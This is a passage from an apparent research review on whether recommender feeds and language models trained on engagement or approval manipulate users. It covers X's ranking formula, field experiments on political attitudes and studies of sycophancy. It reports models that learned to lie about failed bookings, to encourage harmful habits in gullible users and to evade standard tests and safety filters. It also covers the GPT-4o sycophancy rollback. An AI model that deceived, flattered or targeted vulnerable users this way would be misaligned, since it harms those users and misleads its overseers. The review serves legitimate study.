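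In every simulation described here, the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified, and Krueger and colleagues call their news environment an extremely crude representation of reality. The rules contradict one another. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, she becomes keener on left-wing articles in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but keener on right-wing ones in Krueger and colleagues' environment. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, the direction depends on whether she liked the article. A feed that learned to polarise users in the first simulation would have the opposite effect in the second.

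People can also get bored. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that users quickly tire of very similar recommendations. If each partisan item in the ten-step example lowered the chance of a click on the next one, a recommender would gain nothing by showing any, however far ahead it planned. Tampering helps the recommender only if the change in the user lasts long enough to outweigh any clicks lost in producing it.

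Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs could be relatively stable, and so particularly hard to shift by accident, because most people can think critically and meet influences from many directions. They compare such beliefs to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives random handling. If this is correct, removing a system's incentive to change these beliefs would help a lot, because only a systematic strategy could do much harm. The users in their own simulation lacked this stability. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and removing the incentive only slowed it.

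Two models let users resist recommendations instead of accepting them all. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) places opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 and has the platform keep recommending items at one point on it. A user who always clicks ends up at a weighted average of her original opinion and the platform's position. If she gradually reduces her use of the platform, she eventually returns to her original opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to protect their preferences.

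This is a fair challenge to the simulations, in which users have no defence. But the strategy works only for people who notice their opinions drifting and mind enough to act, and slow changes are hard to notice. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* also cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely, even random ones.

A tampering strategy would be harder to learn in a real system than in a simulation. Large platforms often train on logs of what an earlier system showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which reviews YouTube's use of this method, explains that a system can learn from these logs about a new choice of video only if the earlier system had some chance of making it. Long sequences of particular choices are rarer than single ones. If the earlier system showed partisan items at random one time in ten, ten in a row would occur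 about once in every ten billion sequences of ten. An algorithm may be able to learn the strategy by combining shorter sequences, but only if its record of the user shows how far she has already changed.

In live tests, YouTube's method changed watch time by less than 1%. The tests compared individual components with a control version that was itself changing, so they do not measure what the company would gain from planning ahead across its whole recommender. They also provide little evidence about tampering. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a policy that polarised users on purpose produced about as much engagement as a crude baseline, so a platform could see almost no difference in its metrics between two feeds that treat people very differently.

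To find out, researchers would have to measure changes in users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such changes from past behaviour and penalising the unwanted ones, but these predictions still need to be checked against real people, which field experiments on real feeds can do. To isolate the effect of planning, a platform could randomly assign users to two versions of its feed that differ only in γ, and ask them about their interests and opinions before the trial and again several months later.

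## Do the feeds in use today give people what they say they want?

Most recent field experiments on feeds took place on X (formerly Twitter). Researchers have compared the posts in users' feeds with what users say they want when asked, and have measured whether a feed changes political attitudes. Neither kind of study shows what Russell's argument predicts, that a feed learns to change its users because the change raises its reward.

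### What X's feed maximises

X published code for its "For You" feed, the default view in its app, in 2023 and again in several releases in 2026. Documentation from X (2026) for the May release explains how the feed works. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts from elsewhere on the platform that resemble what she has engaged with. A neural network then predicts how likely she is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, following its author or reporting it. The feed scores each post by the formula

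score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is a fixed weight, negative for actions such as blocking and reporting. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, the posts with the highest scores appear first.

X added the weights themselves on August 13, 2026, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times as valuable as a like"; Antipov, 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the August code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predicted actions and gives the same ratio, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

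An example with invented probabilities shows how the weights interact. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 from these two terms. She has only a 4% chance of liking an angry political post, but a 3% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The post scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.023, or about 0.147, so it ranks above the photo. If the chance of a report rose to 0.05%, the post's score would drop to 0.053 and it would rank below the photo.

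The weights multiply predictions of what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all.

This ranker is myopic because its score has no term for what the viewer will do next week. The code includes an option that tries out new posts and learns from the results, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that this option is off by default. The option, too, only estimates which posts will get likes.

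The ranker also uses language models less than its publicity might suggest. Elon Musk, who owns X, said that the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. The network is based on the architecture of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, but it predicts clicks and replies instead of words. It doesn't converse, plan or follow instructions. X does use Grok to predict which posts might break its rules, but Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that the company kept those systems private.

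Academic researchers are giving language models larger roles in recommender systems, such as writing profiles of users or directly choosing which items to recommend. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated what happens when such a system is later trained on its own recommendations. The language models amplified the advantage of popular items, and the items shown to different groups gradually diverged. However, the simulation used standard research datasets, and by default it counted every recommended item as consumed, whereas real users ignore most of what a feed offers them.

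X may not be typical of large platforms. TikTok reportedly ranked videos similarly in 2021, by predicted viewing time, likes and comments. But YouTube has trained parts of its recommender by reinforcement learning, with some weight on later viewing. Results from X therefore can't establish how a feed that plans ahead would affect people.

### What users say about the posts they get

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person's ranked feed would have shown, and the team fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

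Overall, participants rated the ranked feed's tweets slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread). But they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The ranked feed's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and hostile, by 0.24 each. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, even though it added very little to what users said they valued.

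Other researchers have asked users about their values instead of individual tweets. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 X users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers compared each user's answers with the posts in two feeds, one from followed accounts and the other chosen by X. X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values. The researchers' explanation is that people often engage with posts because they disagree with them. This is plausible because X's published formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight.

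*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a milder mismatch. Participants chose the values they wanted to see more of, and software re-ranked their feeds to match, using a language model to label the values in each post. The new order did not correlate with the original one. This suggests that ranking by engagement is unrelated to the values people choose, whereas the Stanford study suggests that it works against them.

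These studies differ partly because "what people say they want" can mean several things. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would prioritise. But they judged their feeds as a whole, weighing the balance of perspectives and trading off trustworthiness against relevance. Someone might welcome one post about an election and dislike a feed with ten of them. A survey that asks about each tweet separately can't measure this kind of preference.

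Ranking by stated preferences can also produce results that many people would dislike. Milli and colleagues built a new feed for each participant from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The small pool of tweets may explain some of this, since about half came from the engagement ranking and there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from.

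Platforms do use some stated preferences. X predicts whether a user will mark a post "not interested" and lowers the post's score if so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the 2023 formula already gave such negative feedback a high weight. The August 2026 code also reserves a place for an occasional survey. But most people rarely press buttons like "not interested", so the system has far more data about what holds their attention than about what they would choose on reflection.

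### Do feeds change political attitudes?

The best-known experiments on whether feed algorithms change political attitudes found no effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but that the academics detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start. Related studies of like-minded sources and reshared posts on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

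Studies of YouTube have also been reassuring. They found little evidence that its recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme videos, as many people had suspected they did. Viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for this material.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching a ranked feed off was the wrong test, because if people follow accounts the feed recommended, they will still see those accounts in a chronological feed. They tested switching the ranked feed both on and off on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and about 3,800 the ranked one.

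The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
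| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These shifts are modest but not trivial. For example, people who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the ranked feed off had no effect, and a lack of statistical power doesn't explain this, since that result comes from the larger group.

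The data on followed accounts support the team's explanation. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The team found that, on a chronological feed, those who had switched would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those who had stayed, so switching off the ranking would not have removed these posts.

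This is good evidence that X's feed changed some people's opinions, but it has limits. Users who had switched from the default feed to the chronological one may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure, and may react more strongly to the same content. Most participants reported their own compliance. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

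The Stanford-led study also found that X serves more "ragebait" to Democrats, for reasons that are unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Part of the reason could be that the ranked feed shows everyone more conservative posts, which Democrats may react to differently. In the 2023 experiment, the ranked feed raised conservative posts' share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%.

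Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, so small effects of particular content may cancel out or go unnoticed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) varied only users' exposure to posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The researchers asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension before the 2024 US election. A language model identified the posts, and after a three-day baseline, the extension spent a week either pushing them far down treated users' feeds or adding more of them.

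Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week's exposure, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The uncertainty is large, however. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

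These results are compatible with the finding that X's own algorithm left polarisation unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 90% of the hostile posts that treated users would otherwise have seen, a far more concentrated change than switching between two ordinary feeds. Their experiment shows that a ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's ranking had done so.

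All of these experiments may also miss platform-wide effects. If a ranking rewards anger, people may learn to write angrier posts, which then appear in chronological feeds too. Changing the feeds of a few thousand users would not change what everyone else posts, so researchers would underestimate the effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues raise this as a limit of both their own study and the Meta experiment. Experiments that took people off Facebook altogether offer a partial check. In one from 2018, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. In another from 2020, it lowered reported support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

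### Did a feed learn to cause the change?

Suppose the ranker predicts that a user is likely to reply to an activist's post about Ukraine. It shows her the post, she argues with the author, and out of curiosity she follows him. Two months later, her view of the war has changed. She also says in a survey that she would rather see less politics. Her feed has gone against her stated preferences and changed her opinions. But the ranker scored the post only on her likely response, so it would have shown her the same post even if her opinions could not change. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, this is not user tampering.

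The conservative tilt of X's feed could be explained in several ways without assuming that the system learned to convert people. Conservative activists may write posts that draw more replies, or the company may have tuned the feed to suit its owner, as critics have suspected. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite research showing that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, well before Musk bought the company, already prioritized right-wing content.

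A gap between what a feed shows and what users say they want is also poor evidence that the feed has tampered with their preferences, because successful tampering would tend to close the gap. Once the conspiracy theorist in the previous section had become a believer, he would tell a researcher he wanted more conspiracy posts, and the survey would record him as satisfied. Milli and colleagues surveyed people only once, after the feed had had time to influence whom they followed and perhaps what they enjoyed. To detect a change in preferences, researchers would need to know what users wanted before they joined.

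Null results on political attitudes are equally inconclusive, because a feed could gain more by making people fonder of short videos or quicker to check their phones than by changing how they vote. In the 2023 experiment, entertainment accounts supplied 52% of the posts in X's ranked feed, compared with 42% in the chronological feed. The surveys covered politics, well-being and use of the platform, but not whether people's tastes in entertainment had changed.

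One result counts against deliberate polarisation as a way to increase engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they removed or added hostile posts, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. If polarising people doesn't increase engagement, training a system on engagement won't reward it for polarising them. But the experiment could have missed small differences, and one week is too short to detect later gains.

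X's myopic ranker could also come to favour lasting influence in two ways. First, its score includes the probability that the viewer will follow the author. A follow changes what the viewer sees for months, so if this term has a positive weight, the formula directly rewards a lasting change. Second, the company's own testing could have a similar effect. Platforms commonly run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a feed, and keep the versions that bring people back more often. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of outer loop can undo myopic training.

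### What researchers would need from the platforms

Outsiders can observe a feed's output and sometimes alter it, but both are difficult. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the hostile posts they added to feeds from other participants' feeds. At the end of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, only 599 people ran the extension that recorded their feeds. The researchers who worked with Meta could change feeds directly, but critics question how far results from such partnerships generalise, and a company can alter its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

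Published code helps with only part of this. X's formula shows which responses count, and outside specialists reviewed the August release before it appeared. But the formula doesn't determine on its own which posts a particular user will get, because that also depends on probabilities from the trained network. The May release included a small pre-trained version of the network that people can run to understand the design, but it may not behave like the one on the live platform. The code is also recent, and the field experiments from 2023 and 2024 all tested the feed before Musk's switch to a "purely AI" system.

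To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test directly, researchers would need the full trained model, its training data, and logs of which posts it considered and showed. They would also need repeated surveys of the same users, linked to those logs. They could then train a second ranker on data adjusted to remove the effect of past recommendations on users' preferences, and check whether the two rankers choose different posts. The adjustment would be the hard part, because it requires estimating how each person would have responded without those recommendations.

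A platform's archive of A/B tests might offer an easier route that doesn't require researchers to model how preferences change. For each test, they could check whether the version the company kept had changed users' tastes more than the one it rejected. If the company regularly kept the version that changed tastes more, even when immediate engagement was about equal, its selection process would be favouring influence, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers would need the metrics behind each decision and some measure of users' tastes before and after the test, which platforms could partly estimate from behaviour. But the archive would also show what the company knew about the effects of its feed when it chose each version, which gives it a reason to keep the records private.

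## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for approval, sales or votes?

A feed like X's can only choose among posts that people have already written, but a language model writes its own text, so training has many more ways to raise a reward that depends on people's reactions. The model may become clearer and better informed, or more flattering and less honest. Researchers have trained small models on the reactions of simulated patients, customers and voters to see what the models would learn. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was based partly on users' ratings.

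The best-known result of such training is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Some of the experiments produced worse behaviour, including lies about completed tasks.

### Why people reward bad answers

Developers usually pay people to rate a model's answers, but many are also interested in using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons: the clicks are free, satisfied users tend to come back, and the model can adapt to individual tastes.

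People like to hear that they are right, and they often rate advice before they know how it turned out. They also can't see everything an assistant did. Suppose a user asks whether to send her manager an angry email. She may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the email brave before her manager has even read it. If she then asks for a restaurant booking and the assistant says the table is booked when the booking failed, she will probably give that a thumbs-up too, because she can't see the error message from the restaurant's website. Some users may even reward harmful answers on purpose, to train the model to give more of them.

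The booking problem gets worse as systems become more agentic. When an assistant only answers questions, the user can read everything it produces, but an agent does much of its work where she can't see it, so her rating depends more on the agent's own report. This is a fairly direct reason to expect more agentic systems to deceive users more, if developers train them on users' ratings.

Paid raters have similar weaknesses, but the model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal their worries and opinions as they talk, and some assistants keep notes from earlier chats.

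### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held conversations that began from situations written by a larger model. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated model held the next round of conversations, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

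They ran this procedure in four settings:

- In therapy talk, a user describes a temptation such as gambling, theft or drugs, and rates the chatbot higher if it encourages him. The trained model did encourage such users. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her pharmacy would be a kind of temporary loan, and advised her on how to avoid discovery.
- In the booking setting, the assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.
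- In the advice setting, a user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication. If she goes ahead, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she rates the rest of the conversation higher. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.
- In the political setting, the model inferred the user's views from a question and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme positions. It had already been quite sycophantic before training.

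Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with three of Google's open Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model. Williams and colleagues didn't instruct any of the models to deceive. The models' replies varied randomly, and training reinforced those that happened to earn better ratings, which the researchers supplied.

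These results differ from the user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where a recommender gave up clicks early to change what its users would click later. Most of the simulated users here already had weaknesses, which the model learned to exploit. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. The advice setting comes closest to tampering, because the model gained by changing what the user did next.

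A model doesn't need a long planning horizon to learn to deceive. In the therapy-talk and politics settings, models were rewarded for a single reply, and conversations in the other two settings lasted two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten turns, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, but training had become so unstable that this result is weak evidence of what would happen with better methods.

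### How the model learned whom to mislead

Many people would rate a therapist more highly for telling them a difficult truth than for encouraging them to gamble or steal. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in therapy talk into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the others rewarded good advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

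Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

An example with invented ratings shows why this policy earns the highest average rating. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are gameable. They rate encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while the other 980 rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 7.94, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A model that encourages the 20 and gives the 980 good advice averages 8.02. If a model switched from giving everyone good advice to this policy, a company that looked only at the average would see it rise by 0.08 and might reasonably conclude that the model had become slightly more helpful.

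Williams and colleagues checked whether the word "gullible" in the notes had made the task too easy, using follow-up tests in which half the users were gameable. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to mislead people who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. They suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another test, the two groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, which shows that a model unsure which kind of user it has can harm people who would never have rewarded it for doing so.

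Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. In one example, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. When notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that it should validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model reminded him of the dangers and offered alternatives.

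Reasoning of this sort seems to meet the test for intent in Carroll and colleagues' account of manipulation, since the model plans around the effect on the user. However, the prompt pushed the model hard to explain its motives, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. Most of the harmful reasoning was also framed as serving the user's wellbeing. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who can build elaborate justifications for what they already want to do.

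### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models with two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that include a hint such as "I think the answer is…", and the test measures whether it follows the hint. In the other, the model comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution, and the test measures whether its comments are more positive when the user claims to have written the work. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

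Training often had no effect on these scores, even when every simulated user had been gameable. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The tests contain no gullible patient asking for permission to gamble, so they don't prompt the behaviour that the model learned.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in some situations that weren't used in training. For example, the model trained to give risky advice also lied consistently about bookings, although it was never trained on booking tasks. The public tests didn't include the situations where the behaviour carried over.

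A language model acting as a judge did better when it read conversations like those used in training. It recognised most of the harmful replies in the therapy talk and politics settings, but often missed the subtler ones in the booking and advice settings. Usually only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations. An outside auditor would have to guess which users the model had learned to treat differently, and would be unlikely to test for a trait such as liking red.

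### Attempts to repair the training

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. In therapy conversations, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer, even though it still gave vulnerable users harmful encouragement.

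They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter: a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

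Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The judge caught the false claims of success, so the model stopped making them and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, which still kept the error hidden. A remark about the weather in New York looks considerate, and the judge often let it through, even though Williams and colleagues had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding one was deceptive. A customer would discover a false booking at the airport, but one who is talked out of the trip may never learn that anything went wrong.

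In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became somewhat harmful because it learned from borderline cases that passed the filter. If the highest-rated conversation that passes is always the one closest to the filter's limit, training will keep moving the model towards that limit. A better judge would presumably help, but training would still reward any harmful behaviour the judge missed.

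### Sales, votes and likes

A company may care more about beating its competitors than about ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for winning over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay true to the product description, biography or article.

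For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people deciding which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. One training method made the model more likely to write the message that most of this audience chose. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. El and Zou used 1,024 items of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems.

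El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. They also report that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more posts that encouraged harmful behaviour.

The gains and harms are measured on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one. The harms are relative increases, often from a low starting point. The first two comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from the version of Llama trained only on the audience's choices, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from the version that also learned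 from comments. In the elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

The table matches each gain with the change in the same model.

| Task | Model and training | Contests won | Problem | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, choices only | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
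| Sales | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

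The evidence is weakest for sales. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check, two of which flagged the same share of pitches before and after training. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much clearer, since the share roughly tripled and hardly varied between runs. On the same task, Llama became more popular while inventing fewer figures, so competition for likes doesn't always make a model less accurate.

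"Disinformation" also has an unusual meaning here. A message counted as disinformation only if it contained a number that wasn't in the source. In one example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. This error matters in a news report, but most people would expect disinformation to be intended to mislead. The check would also miss a false claim that contained no numbers.

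The results are more convincing as evidence of inconsistency. The models had clear instructions to stay faithful to their sources, but training for popularity made them violate those instructions more often in most of the cases El and Zou examined. The simulated audience based its choice only on the two messages, so an attractive made-up claim could win, and the reward didn't penalise it. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

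### How much simulated users can tell us

El and Zou repeated their experiments with a different simulated audience. The first consisted of characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For the second, they gave only each person's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Populist language and misrepresentation again increased, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. But on average, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Half of the main findings therefore depended on how the researchers described the audience.

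They also tested one of the sales models on real people. Across 49 pairs of pitches, 38 participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 of 925 times (56.2%), very close to its success rate in the simulation. This suggests that simulated shoppers can predict which pitches people will like. However, the statistical test treated all 925 answers as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. The participants didn't buy anything or find out which claims were false. Real customers can return a disappointing product and write a bad review, which might teach a model to be more accurate.

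Williams and colleagues acknowledge similar problems with their simulations. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who start smoking don't reliably enjoy a better conversation afterwards. They argue that the simulations need only resemble a small minority of real users, because the model learned to target such a minority. This is a reasonable argument that such training can produce manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. That depends on how many real users reward harmful answers and how heavily a company weights their ratings.

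Experiments with real users would be costly and, in settings like therapy talk, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues cite a lower-risk study with real participants, in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Those platforms may also attract more vulnerable people, so the cases can't show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

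### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, provided evidence from real users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

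OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the users' clicks had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

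This fits the mechanism Williams and colleagues had described some months earlier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. OpenAI would have needed to train the same model with and without the new reward to do that, and it reports no such comparison in either of its accounts. The model was also sycophantic towards users in general, and OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to single out vulnerable ones.

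OpenAI's release checks failed to catch the problem, and none of them tested for sycophancy. The standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. User approval therefore influenced the model twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason for release, much like in the outer loops that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

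People outside the company focused on the new reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI didn't give up thumbs-up data, but it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

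OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. As with feeds that plan ahead, this change should help with flattery that users eventually tire of, but not with flattery they continue to enjoy.

### What sycophancy does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how often models take the user's side and what happens when they do. They tested 11 leading models on several kinds of question, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the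 person's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47% higher, apparently in percentage points.

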